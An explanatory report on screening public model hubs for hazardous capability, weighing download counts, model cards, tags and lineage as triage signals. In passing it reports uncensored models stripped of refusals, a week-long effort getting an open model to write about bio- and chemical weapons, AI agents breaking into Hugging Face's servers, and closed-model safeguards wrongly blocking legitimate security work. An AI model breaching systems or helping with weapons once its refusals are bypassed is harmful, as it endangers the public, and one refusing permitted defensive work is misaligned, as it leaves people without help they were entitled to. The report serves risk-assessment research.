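# Can the models on public hubs be screened for hazardous capability?

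## Model hubs, derivatives and the capabilities being looked for

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload and download trained AI models. The largest, Hugging Face, held more than three million public model repositories in late 2026. People download models to their own machines, run them, alter them and often upload the result under a new name. Nearly all models on the hub do ordinary work such as sorting photographs, transcribing speech or answering questions. Some may also be able to give real help to a person planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack, but no public list identifies them. Finding them takes specialists, and there are far too few to check every model. Screening a hub means using easily collected signals to decide which models the specialists should examine.

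The problem is specific to models that people can download. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, as Anthropic did when it banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts that case with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot see or stop what they do with it.

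### What a hub holds

Each entry on a hub is a repository. Its main content is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model; a large language model has billions of them. It usually also holds settings files, a model card (a descriptive page written by the uploader or generated by a tool) and structured metadata. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected this metadata for every public model on Hugging Face. It includes the model's name, uploader, likes, downloads, creation date and task, along with tags for its licence, its languages and the model it came from. Hugging Face's metadata often lacks languages, derivations, training methods and data sources, so Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, hired trained annotators to fill these in for 2,875 heavily downloaded models.

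A repository can also change after its first upload. The OECD's methodological note *Hugging Face* describes the site as a central place for sharing and versioning models. Versioning matters for testing because a result applies only to the version of the files that was tested.

In 2019 the hub was a way to distribute versions of BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. When it passed one million public models, its co-founder Clément Delangue named a few famous ones and added "999,984 others", according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*. Laufer and colleagues found 1.86 million models in their 2025 study, and Longpre and colleagues counted 1.88 million in data that run to August of that year. Growth then sped up. A report by Hugging Face itself, summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), put the number of public model repositories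 at 2.43 million at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, by the security researcher Düzgün (2026), gives the newest exact count, 3,273,389 repositories, from a malware scan of the whole hub on 26 November 2026. The 2026 figures imply a net gain of about 2,500 repositories a day, so any screen would have to run continuously to stay up to date.

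These are counts of repositories, and the number of distinct models is probably a good deal lower. Several repositories may hold copies of the same weights, and some hold nothing. The security company JFrog traced at least 201 model repositories to a single spam campaign in November 2026, and TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that some of them were empty. An expert with a list of candidates would want the duplicates and empty repositories removed before starting.

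### Four kinds of derivative

Hundreds of thousands of the repositories are derivatives, models made from an existing base model. There are four common ways to make one.

A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further on new data. A school might take a general chat model, train it for a few hours on corrected Welsh exercises, and upload the result as a Welsh tutor. The training slightly changes the weights, so the tutor is a new model with the same size and architecture as the original.

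An adapter is a small add-on file that changes how a base model behaves when the two run together. It does not alter the base model's weights, and it does not work without the base model. An illustrator could train one to make an image generator produce watercolour-style pictures. Work of this kind is very popular. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most recorded children is an image generator, and Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of developers who adapt base models for artistic purposes.

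A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and doesn't require new training. Someone with one fine-tune that writes good Italian and another that summarises recipes might merge them to try to get a model that summarises recipes in Italian. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than the other kinds of derivative.

A quantization is a compressed copy of a model that stores the same weights at lower precision, much like rounding 3.14159 to 3.1. It can let someone run a large chat model on an old laptop. Longpre and colleagues report a fivefold rise in the use of quantization, which they link to the growing size of the models people download.

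A single model family can include different kinds of derivatives. Laufer and colleagues find 146 descendants of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 over five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantizations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Other families are far larger. In its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appear each day.

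### Why tests of a base model do not settle the matter

A developer's pre-release test covers only one set of weights. Even if thorough testing finds that the base model cannot give an attacker serious help, that finding does not cover the derivatives other people later make from it, usually without the developer's knowledge. At the rate Qwen derivatives appear, no developer could repeat a full assessment for each one.

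Whether this matters depends on how much a derivative can differ from its parent. A quantization is meant to behave like the original and usually comes close, so the original's test result is a reasonable guide. That result is a less reliable guide to a fine-tune, because people make fine-tunes to get something the base model does badly. Delangue took the millionth model as a sign that models specialised for one field, language or type of hardware often do better than a single general one. If that is true of Welsh or tax law, there is no obvious reason why virology would be different. The same goes for an adapter, which often achieves the same result as a fine-tune with less computation. The parents' test results may not predict how a merge of their weights will perform, and the person who made the merge may not have checked.

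There is some indirect evidence that derived models differ from their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that the declared task differs in 23% of parent–child pairs; for example, a model labelled "text generation" may have a child labelled "text classification". Fine-tuned children also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, which suggests that derivation narrows models as well as extending them. But uploaders can change these labels without changing what a model can do, and can add a dangerous skill without updating the labels. The 23% figure shows that children differ from their parents often enough to make inheritance a poor assumption, but it does not measure how often a fine-tuned model gains an ability that its parent lacked.

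The base model's result is still a good guess for most fine-tunes, because most are trained on harmless material. A few hours of training on Welsh exercises, for example, will not teach a model to culture bacteria. The guess is least reliable for the few derivatives whose makers trained them on the subjects that worry experts, which are the models a screen is meant to find.

### Capability, refusal and malware

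Hazardous capability here means the ability to give substantial help with serious biological, chemical or cyber harm. Help is substantial when it takes a person well beyond what they could get from a search engine and a textbook, so recounting the history of nerve agents does not count. Harm is serious when many people could die or an essential service could fail, which excludes petty fraud and most nuisance hacking. Neither threshold is exact, so two teams of careful experts could set them slightly differently and identify different models on the same hub as hazardous.

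A hazardous capability also does not imply that anyone intends harm, especially in computer security, where attack and defence require much the same skills. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate. According to CBS News, it did so because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked it.

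That episode also shows the difference between what a model can do and whether it will do it, since the closed models declined for reasons unrelated to skill. Most developers train their chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and an uncensored model is a derivative that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses them. Such models are common. CBS News found more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face under one search term for them, and Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, told the broadcaster that every open-weight model has an uncensored version.

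Those 8,000 listings would make a poor list of dangerous models. Many would be weak, because the alteration makes a model more willing to answer but adds no knowledge. A small model that knew no chemistry will now answer badly where it used to decline. The list would also omit strong models that still refuse, and refusals are weak protection. Mindgard needed a week to get an unaltered open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot to write about bioweapons and chemical weapons. The CBS News account of that work lists the subjects the model would write about but gives no expert verdict on whether its instructions would have worked, so the episode provides evidence about refusals but little about capability.

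Malware is a different problem. It is a hostile program hidden in a repository's files, and it harms the person who downloads them. A harmless spelling corrector can carry malware, and Düzgün found that an infected file can hold a model that answers normally. A model with hazardous capability can also be in files that contain no malware.

The confusion matters because hubs are scanned for malware, and a reader could easily assume that the scans also cover hazardous capability. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Protect AI, a security company that works with Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and found some 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. (The number examined exceeds the number of public models on the hub at the time, so it presumably includes something besides current public repositories.) Scanners of this type look for suspicious code, but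 a model's knowledge of toxins is spread across its weights, and detecting it requires running the model and examining the output.

### Models that cannot answer questions

An examiner can test a chat model by asking it questions in plain English and comparing its replies with what an expert would have said. Specialised biological models instead take sequences of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA or proteins. They may output another sequence, a predicted shape, or a score for how likely a given sequence is. In a typical harmless use, a researcher hides one letter of an enzyme's sequence and has the model predict it, to learn which changes the enzyme might tolerate.

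A model that only completes biological sequences cannot answer written questions about bioweapons, so the examiner needs biological tasks whose answers have already been established in the laboratory. The examiner then needs to judge whether success at those tasks would help anyone cause harm. The distinction between capability and refusal mostly disappears, since the model has never been trained to refuse and an uncensored version would have no refusals to remove.

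Biological models are easy to overlook on a hub. The label "fill-mask", for example, covers any model that predicts a missing element in a sequence, whether the sequence is an English sentence or a protein. A screen designed for chatbots could discard a biological model at the first step because the model can't process the screen's text questions.

### Triage and its errors

Triage here means using easily obtained signals to decide which models get resource-intensive tests. The natural design is a series of filters, starting with those that need the fewest resources. Early filters might use task labels to drop speech recognisers and image classifiers, set aside models that hardly anybody downloads, or search model cards and tags for worrying subjects. They might also use lineage, the record of which model came from which, to group near-identical copies so that only one from each group needs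 testing. The remaining models would go through a proxy evaluation, a quick automated test whose score is meant to predict the result of a fuller expert assessment, and experts would assess only the models left after that.

The early steps of screening need little storage or computing power. The entire metadata collection of Laufer and colleagues takes up about 500 megabytes without the model cards and about 10 gigabytes with them. The weights of a single language model with seven billion parameters, at the precision developers commonly use for release, take up about 14 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop can search the descriptions of the whole hub, but running even a short test on every model would require downloading and loading all of their weights.

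Three quantities describe how well a filter works. The base rate is the share of all models that are hazardous. Recall is the share of hazardous models that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless models that it flags.

Suppose a hub has 1,000 models, of which 10 are hazardous, a base rate of 1%. A filter flags 8 of the 10 (80% recall) and 99 of the 990 harmless models (a 10% false-positive rate). Experts now have 107 models to test instead of 1,000, and 8 of the 107 are hazardous. The other two hazardous models are among the 893 that nobody will examine further.

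A second filter, applied only to the 107, might keep 6 of the 8 hazardous models and 11 of the 99 harmless ones. That would leave 17 models, which a small team could manage, and about one in three would be hazardous. But 4 of the original 10 hazardous models would be gone. Because each filter can only remove models, recall for the whole series is the product of the recall of each filter, here 80% times 75%, or 60%. Five filters that each keep 90% of the hazardous models that reach them would together keep 59%.

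The example also makes screening look easier than it is, because it starts from a known number of hazardous models, which nobody has for a real hub. Experts discover false alarms when they test the flagged models and find most of them harmless, but they can discover missed models only by testing some of the discarded ones too. With 2 hazardous models among 893 discards, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 11% of the time. A screen could therefore miss a fifth of the hazardous models, and its operators might still believe it had missed none.

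Shortening the list is therefore easy, since download counts alone could reduce three million repositories to a hundred in an afternoon. It is less clear whether any combination of downloads, descriptions, tags, lineage and quick tests can produce a list that is short enough for experts to work through and still includes the models with hazardous capabilities.

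## Choosing models by download count

Hugging Face publishes a download count for each model, so anyone can sort the hub by popularity in minutes. The argument for screening the most popular models first is that few attackers can have a model that almost nobody has downloaded. How well this works depends on what the count records and on whether the harm takes many attackers or only one.

### How Hugging Face counts a download

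To avoid counting one download dozens of times when a repository holds many files, Hugging Face counts only requests for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. It chooses these files for each type of model, and the default is a small settings file. Every request counts as a download, whether it fetches the file or only asks for details such as its size or date. A program that checks for updates every morning can therefore add 30 downloads a month without transferring any weights. Hugging Face also says in its documentation for publishers that it does not remove repeat downloads by the same user.

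Longpre and colleagues had access to the hub's internal logs, so they could clean the download counts. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, many of which hardly anyone but the developer uses. In some analyses they also counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because older models attract a lot of automated traffic. For example, an automatic test for vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly downloads OPT-125M, a small model that few people use.

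The window is better for studying trends than for screening. It excludes robots, but it also excludes every real user of a model more than a year old, and a model keeps any hazardous capability as it ages. An outside screener also could not apply the per-user rule, because the public figures do not show who made each request.

### What each cut-off leaves

Suppose, for illustration, that a team of specialists needs one week to assess one model. We can then estimate how the cut-offs in Longpre and colleagues' data would affect the workload.

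| Models kept | Share of all downloads | Work for one team |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.88 million | 100% | about 36,000 years |
| The 851,000 with at least 200 downloads | 97.6% | about 16,000 years |
| A sample of 2,875 leading models | 49.6% | about 55 years |

A cutoff of 200 downloads removes more than half of the hub's models but only 2.4% of downloads. The discarded models, about a million of them, average roughly 50 downloads each. The remaining 851,000 are still far too many to test. A large institute could test the leading sample, since a dozen teams could finish it in under five years, but that sample leaves out half of all downloads.

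That sample is also historical. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks from June 2020 on, so it includes models that were popular for only one week in 2021. A current list could be much shorter. *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026) covers the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top 100 had 53.4% of the downloads within that group, and the top 500 had 79.1%. One team could assess the top 100 in about two years.

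Newer figures for the whole hub show downloads even more concentrated, but they are hard to reconcile with the older ones. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's August report, 1.5% of repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. In the same summary, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. Longpre and colleagues found twice as many a year earlier, on a smaller hub. The number of models with at least 200 lifetime downloads should not fall like this, so the two analyses probably count differently, though neither explains the gap. A screener who adopts "200 downloads" as a threshold would have to specify which count it refers to.

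### When popularity matters

Downloads measure exposure, meaning how many people have a model within reach. Exposure is one of three terms in the expected harm from a model:

expected harm = users × chance of misuse × severity

The chance of misuse is the probability that any one user causes a given harm with the model's help, and severity is the damage done each time. If the model can't help with that harm, the chance is zero and the model's popularity doesn't matter.

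Among image-editing tools that can undress a person in a photograph, it makes sense to test the most popular first, because they receive more requests to do so and the severity per picture is about the same. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, provides some evidence of how common such requests are. Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own image-editing tools on Hugging Face for a week and logged what visitors asked for, returning an error message instead of a picture every time. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 60% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. The report could not tell how many of the people pictured were real. At that rate, if each user makes one request, a tool with a million users receives 600,000 such requests and a tool with 50 users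 receives 30.

Suppose an attack with a biological weapon would kill 100,000 people. A general chat model has a million users, and each has a one in 100 million chance of both wanting to carry out such an attack and being able to do it with the model's help. The expected number of attacks is 0.01, so the expected harm is 1,000 deaths. A fine-tune specialised in virology has only 50 users, but if the chance for each is one in 5,000, the expected harm is the same. A cut-off at 200 downloads would still discard the fine-tune.

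Both probabilities are invented, and the result depends on the difference between them. If the chance per user were the same for both models, the popular one would again be 20,000 times worse. The argument for worrying about the obscure model is that its 50 users are not a random draw from the million. Most people who download a chat model want help with ordinary work, but someone planning an attack who has the training to carry it out has a reason to look for the model that helps most, even if few others use it. A less patient attacker may just take a famous model, which would make download count a somewhat better guide. It is hard to see how anyone could measure which type of attacker is more common.

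The number of people who have a model matters much more for some cyber harms than for others. If a model helps unskilled criminals extort small businesses, the damage grows with the number of criminals who have it. But the number of other users hardly matters if the model helps one expert group shut down a power grid.

### Popular models and capable models

Download counts are of limited use for finding models that could contribute to rare catastrophes, because the most downloaded models are mostly not the most capable. The AI Wire reports that models with fewer than one billion parameters take 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion take 1%. One small model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers for search, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. It cannot generate text, so it cannot write instructions for an attack. In Longpre and colleagues' leading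 sample, models that generate text account for only 22% of downloads.

A screener could remove many of these models by task label before ranking the rest, which would reduce the bias towards small models. Hugging Face (2026) cites a comparison of the ten most popular models in each size class, in which the median model with one to nine billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the median model with more than 100 billion.

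Among models of the same size, popularity is some guide to capability, but it misses the strongest models, which are the ones a screen most needs to find. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four families on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, comparing fine-tunes only with relatives of the same size. In the family of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a fine-tune picked at random answered 60% of the questions correctly, the best of the popular versions 71%, and the best model in the family 75%. The typical obscure fine-tune was worse than the popular versions, but about 40 models in the family were better. The gap was wider on school mathematics, where a rarely downloaded fine-tune scored 96.0% and the popular choice 83.2%. In a family descended from the French model Mistral 7B, the best obscure fine-tune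 scored 80.7% on the same test and the popular version 40.6%.

Some of these fine-tunes may have been trained on questions close to those in the tests, and none of the tests covered a hazardous subject. Even so, the pattern is evidence against using a popularity cut-off. The experts want the few models that are strongest in one skill, and a cut-off could exclude them, because over 90% of the models on the hub get 15 or fewer downloads a month.

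Popular models tend to be better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 Hugging Face models, compared the top 10% by downloads or likes with the bottom 80%. The popular models consistently had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code. Good documentation may attract users, or developers with many users may document their models more carefully. Either way, a capable model with an empty card could easily rank low by downloads.

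### Errors in the counts

Download counts are flawed even as a measure of exposure. Automated traffic keeps old models at the top. According to The AI Wire's summary, none of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and thirteen date from 2022. Sorting by likes avoids much of this traffic but gives an almost entirely different list, with only one model in the top 25 on both measures.

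Some counts are too low. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, an uploader reported that people were downloading a model by two different routes and the counter registered neither. When the uploader added a dummy settings file unrelated to the model, the counter registered requests for that file. A low count therefore does not prove that few people have the model. All-time counts can also fall. Another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), records drops of between 3.6% and 10.4% for three well-known models over five days in June. Hugging Face's staff replied that this was a known issue.

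A model's downloads can be split across many copies, so the count for any one repository can understate its reach. If ten people each upload a compressed copy of the same fine-tune and each copy gets 150 downloads, the model has reached up to 1,500 people while every repository stays below 200. Such copying is routine. Of 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, Qwen itself published 54. A screener can add up the downloads of all the copies if the lineage records are good enough. In some of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues similarly credited a derivative's downloads to its base model. That reflects the base model's reach more fairly, but a screen that did the same would not show which derivative people were using.

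A hub's download count leaves out people who get the model elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users re-uploaded thousands of image models to Hugging Face after Civitai, another sharing site, had banned them. Hugging Face's counts would exclude everyone who had already used those models on Civitai. Download counts also don't capture private use. A company can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers from its own servers, and a group can pass the files around on a disk.

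A new model starts with no downloads, and Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A screen that waits for a high lifetime total would therefore reach many models after most of their users had already downloaded them. Ranking by recent downloads would shorten the delay but not remove it, because a model must still be downloaded widely before it ranks high.

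### The AI Forensics audit

Despite these problems, testing the most prominent tools first can work well for some kinds of harm. AI Forensics published the logging experiment described above on 28 July 2026 as part of a wider audit, which also tested what image-editing models on the hub would do.

The audit started from Spaces, which are demos that run in a browser without installation. On 25 June, Bouchaud and Semenzin took the image-editing Spaces ranked highest by Hugging Face's default "relevance" sort and identified the models behind them. Press coverage, such as Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026), was roughly right to call these the most popular tools, but the ranking is Hugging Face's own and not a list by downloads. The auditors gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one short, plain request to undress her.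 They used no tricks to get around refusals. Seven of the top nine models complied.

The auditors examined only nine models and did not choose them at random, so the finding does not show how common the ability is among the hub's other image editors. This is a minor weakness for this harm, because the tools people see first are likely to do much of the damage. The finding prompted a US senator to write to Hugging Face two days later, asking what review such tools went through before they became public (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

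The test was easy because anyone can look at the picture and see within seconds whether the model did what was asked. A successful picture shows both that the model has the ability and that it will use it. A program can do much of this checking. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, August 2026) describes a system, built from freely available parts, for detecting models that can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It checks whether the face in the output matches the face in the input and whether the output contains nudity. Of the 55 image-editing Spaces that were trending most, 83% ran on a framework that generally lets other programs send requests, and the system found several Spaces that could undress people. Somebody must still choose how similar two faces have to be to count as a match, and the system misses sexualised pictures of clothed people and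 fake pictures of celebrities made without an input photograph.

Biological and chemical capabilities are rarely obvious from a model's output. A lay reader usually can't tell whether a written protocol for growing a virus would work, and can't interpret a protein sequence at all. A specialist has to check the answer line by line, and some mistakes would show up only in a laboratory.

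## Searching model cards and training-data tags

The text in a model's repository often indicates what the model is for, information that download counts don't provide. A screener can collect this text for the whole hub without downloading any weights. A text search could find a virology fine-tune with 50 users if its card mentions viruses, even though the model would fall below most download cut-offs. But a search can only find what uploaders choose to write, and many write very little.

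### The text in a repository

Hugging Face lets programs request a structured record for every model. Laufer and colleagues collected these records in lists of up to 1,000 models, then fetched the model cards one at a time.

Suppose a university group uploads a model that sorts virology abstracts by topic. The model's record could contain a task tag ("text-classification"), a dataset tag naming the collection of abstracts, a licence tag and a tag linking to the group's paper. The card could explain how the group trained the model and who should use it. A screener with all this information could decide within a minute that the model is probably harmless.

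The licence is the least useful of these because it reveals almost nothing about capability. A licence specific to Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models does show which family a derivative came from, but derivatives don't always keep their parent's licence. In Laufer and colleagues' data, 15% of parent–child pairs have different licences, and the change is usually from a restrictive licence to a permissive one.

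A linked paper is more useful, since a program can look up its title, abstract and subject. When Laufer and colleagues did this across the hub, the most common subjects were machine learning and "computers and society". The second probably ranks so high because the hub's standard card template links to a paper on the carbon emissions of machine learning, which belongs to both subjects. A screener would have to remove such template links before treating a linked paper as evidence about a model.

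Dataset tags can be just as uninformative. The most common one in Laufer and colleagues' data is "imagefolder", a generic label for pictures loaded from a folder, which doesn't indicate whether they show cats or cell cultures.

### How much is missing

Laufer and colleagues found model cards for 67% of the 1.86 million models, which leaves about 613,000 with none. The median card has about 238 words. The shortest has 11 characters, and the longest has about 2.8 million words.

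A derivative's model card is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Training software writes these cards, which typically record the parent model and the training settings but leave the uploader to describe the model's purpose. Laufer and colleagues found such phrases only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters. This is a problem for screening because these are the derivatives that have been trained on something new.

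Structured tags have more gaps than cards do. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined a list of 1,048,575 models from January 2025. An Excel spreadsheet can hold exactly that many rows below a header, so the list was probably cut off at that limit and does not give the size of the hub. They studied 317,133 language models in detail, looking for each model's licence and method of derivation in several places, including the tags and the settings file.

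| Information | Share of models with it | Models examined |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 67% | 1.86 million (Laufer and colleagues) |
| Task tag | 49% | 1.05 million (Ajibode and colleagues) |
| Method of derivation | 47% | 317,133 language models (Ajibode and colleagues) |
| Licence | 41% | 317,133 language models (Ajibode and colleagues) |

Filtering by task tag looks like the easiest step in a screen, but missing tags make it less effective. A screener who discards every model tagged for computer vision, audio, reinforcement learning or tabular data, but keeps every untagged model to be safe, would remove about 152,000 entries from Ajibode and colleagues' list and leave 85% of the total. Discarding the untagged models as well would remove half the entries without any evidence about what they do.

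A screener would most like to know what data a model was trained on, but developers increasingly don't disclose it. Among the heavily downloaded models that Longpre and colleagues annotated, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The share going to models whose developers disclosed nothing about the data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%.

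These percentages cover only popular models and give more weight to the most downloaded ones. Obscure fine-tunes probably name their data less often, since popular models tend to have better documentation. A program that reads only dataset tags would also find less than Longpre and colleagues' human annotators did.

### A search for uncensored models

Despite these gaps, a text search can work well when uploaders want people to find their models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, used one to look for uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

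The researchers started with 55 search terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese. They treated 43 as strong signals and 12 as meaningful only in context. They searched the hub's models and datasets for these terms, and also collected every repository from 15 accounts known for publishing many uncensored models. Together, the two methods produced 17,727 candidates.

GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, then sorted the candidates into five categories:

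| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

Removing the false positives left 12,360 repositories. Testing could start with the 3,471 originals, because a compressed copy usually behaves much like its source. There are about 2.4 copies per original on average, but one producer's 192 originals account for roughly 1,800 copies, and three accounts made 52% of all the copies. 10a Labs counted repositories and did not check for identical weights, so some of the "originals" may duplicate each other.

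Text triage on this scale costs very little. If the candidates' cards are of average length for the hub (436 words), they contain about 7.7 million words. If a language model can read a million words for $2, it could read all the candidates' cards for about $15, and all 1.25 million cards in Laufer and colleagues' data for about $1,100. At that price, a screener could skip the search terms and have the model read every card on the hub, which would also find uncensored models whose descriptions contain none of the 55 terms.

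10a Labs did not measure what share of uncensored models its search found (recall) or what share of the repositories it flagged belonged on the list (precision). GPT-5 classified each candidate once, and no human checked its answers. Crawling known accounts probably did little to find models from small producers, since 61% of producers had published only one uncensored model. The search depended almost entirely on its search terms to find those models. A graph-based search that 10a Labs cites identified a similar number of uncensored models, about 11,000, but the two searches may have found different ones.

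Sampling the unmatched repositories would give a rough estimate of the search's recall. The 12,360 repositories the search found are about 0.5% of the 2.43 million on the hub at the start of 2026. If it missed the same number, a random sample of 1,000 unmatched repositories should contain about five of them. A language model could pick out those with informative cards, but somebody would have to run the models whose cards are blank to see whether they refuse harmful requests.

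The results also go out of date quickly. Producers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated much of the work. After that, they published about 338 a month.

Even a complete list of uncensored models would not show which ones have hazardous capability, because removing refusals adds no knowledge. About 41% of the repositories hold models with three to eight billion parameters, which are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Their makers seem to choose base models that many people can run, and these are rarely the most capable ones. The label is also an imperfect guide to refusals. In a 2025 study by Sokhansanj that 10a Labs cites, uncensored models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests.

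10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site for sharing computer code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models. It classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, including nine repositories for generating malware. 10a Labs argues that descriptions of applications are more informative about how people use models than the models' own metadata. A screener could therefore move a model up the list if several malicious tools rely on it. But 10a Labs also found that the malicious behaviour came from the applications' instructions and design, and that nobody had further modified the underlying models. A tool advertised for writing malware is weak evidence that its model can write working malware, although it is good evidence of what the tool's author intended.

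### A search for capability

A search for hazardous capability could use the same fields, but it would look for terms that name subjects instead of claims about refusals. Those terms would also match many harmless models.

| Subject | Text that would point to it | Harmless models it would also catch |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Dataset tags or cards that mention viruses; linked virology papers; "fill-mask" together with words such as "protein" or "genome" | Models that sort COVID-19 papers, support vaccine research or predict which posts will go viral |
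| Toxicology | Dataset tags for chemical toxicity; linked toxicology papers; classification tasks that take molecules as input | Filters for toxic comments, drug-safety tools, models that identify pollutants |
| Exploit development | Datasets of software flaws; linked computer-security papers; text generation together with code | Code reviewers, malware detectors, tutors for security students |

Single-word searches work badly because, on a hub full of language models, a word like "toxicity" often refers to insults rather than poisons. Also requiring a chemistry paper or a chemical dataset would remove most of the models that filter insulting comments. The task tag would be of limited help, because chemists often write molecules as strings of letters and symbols, so a model that predicts whether a compound is poisonous can have the same "text-classification" tag as one that detects insults.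 A language model could easily tell the two apart by reading their cards, provided the cards give some indication of what the models are for.

Some harmless and hazardous models will have nearly the same description. A pharmaceutical company trains a model to recognise poisonous compounds so that its chemists can avoid them, but someone else could use it to look for poisons. The description of a security tool that finds flaws for programmers to fix could also fit a tool for attackers. A text search can identify the subject of such a model, but not how capable it is. A student's weekend project and a highly capable fine-tune may name the same dataset and link to the same paper, so someone would have to test them to tell them apart.

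A search for hazardous capabilities would probably produce a higher share of false positives than 10a Labs' search for uncensored models. About 30% of the candidates in that search were false positives, even though people who publish uncensored models use a distinctive vocabulary. Terms from virology and computer security are much less selective, because most people who write about viruses or software flaws are trying to stop them. The search would also need terms in several languages, as 10a Labs' did.

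General-purpose models are a more serious gap. A large chat model may contain more virology knowledge than any small specialist model, but its card is likely to list languages and general test scores without mentioning viruses, so a subject search would miss it. A screener could test the largest base models separately, whatever their cards contain, since there are few of them compared with derivatives. The text search would then only have to find specialist models, which are also the ones a download cut-off is most likely to miss.

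Linked papers may be the best text signal for identifying specialised biological models, because academic groups have a reason to publish their methods. Some groups will not link to the paper from their repositories, so starting from the scientific literature can turn up models that a search of the hub would miss.

### Filling in missing metadata

Software can sometimes fill in fields that an uploader leaves blank. Ajibode and colleagues built a system that predicts a model's task, licence, method of derivation, architecture and software library from its remaining tags and its settings file, which describes the model's structure. Transformers, the most common software library on the hub, needs this file to load a model, so an uploader who deletes it makes the model harder to use.

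The system uses only the names of the settings in the settings file, not their values, because some settings appear mainly in certain kinds of model. For example, a quantized model often has settings for the number of bits per weight. Ajibode and colleagues trained the system on models with known labels, then measured how often it correctly predicted the labels of models not used in training.

It predicted the correct task for 93.4% of models when given both tags and settings. Accuracy was 83.6% with the settings file alone, which is what a screener would have if an uploader removed every tag. Accuracy from settings alone drops to 48.1% when rare tasks count as much as common ones. This matters because the models a screener is looking for may well have unusual tasks.

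The test also left out all models without a task tag, which are the ones that most need labelling. Ajibode and colleagues wanted to study only language models, and an untagged model might handle images or audio instead. The excluded models averaged 168 downloads, against 2,168 for tagged models, and may differ in other ways too. The system also can't help a screener discard image or audio models, because it was trained only on language models. It could still help estimate whether an untagged language model generates text or classifies it.

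The system does not identify a model's training data, which is what a screener most wants to know. It records only whether a model has a dataset tag, so a model trained on Wikipedia looks the same as one trained on virology papers. Extending the system to predict the subject of the training data would be difficult, because settings files contain little information about it. Derivatives keep an average of 98.2% of the settings listed in their parent's file. If one person fine-tunes a chat model on Welsh exercises and another fine-tunes the same model on virology, the two settings files could be identical even though the weights would differ.

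### If tags attract scrutiny

A text search relies on uploaders to describe their models accurately, and they would have less reason to do so if the descriptions led to an investigation. Uploaders of uncensored models still have a strong incentive to label them as such, because people search for the label and uploaders who dropped it would lose part of their audience. 10a Labs found that one of the largest redistributors chose models by looking for such keywords in their names and metadata. This incentive doesn't apply to someone who shares a model with a dozen acquaintances by sending them a link.

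Subject tags are easy to omit. Deleting a dataset tag does not change how a model works, and people who need a virology model can find it through a paper or a colleague. A legitimate laboratory might leave the tag out to avoid weeks of questions, and a person with bad intentions would have no reason to add it. A screener could not treat a blank record as suspicious, because about half the models in Ajibode and colleagues' list lacked even a task tag.

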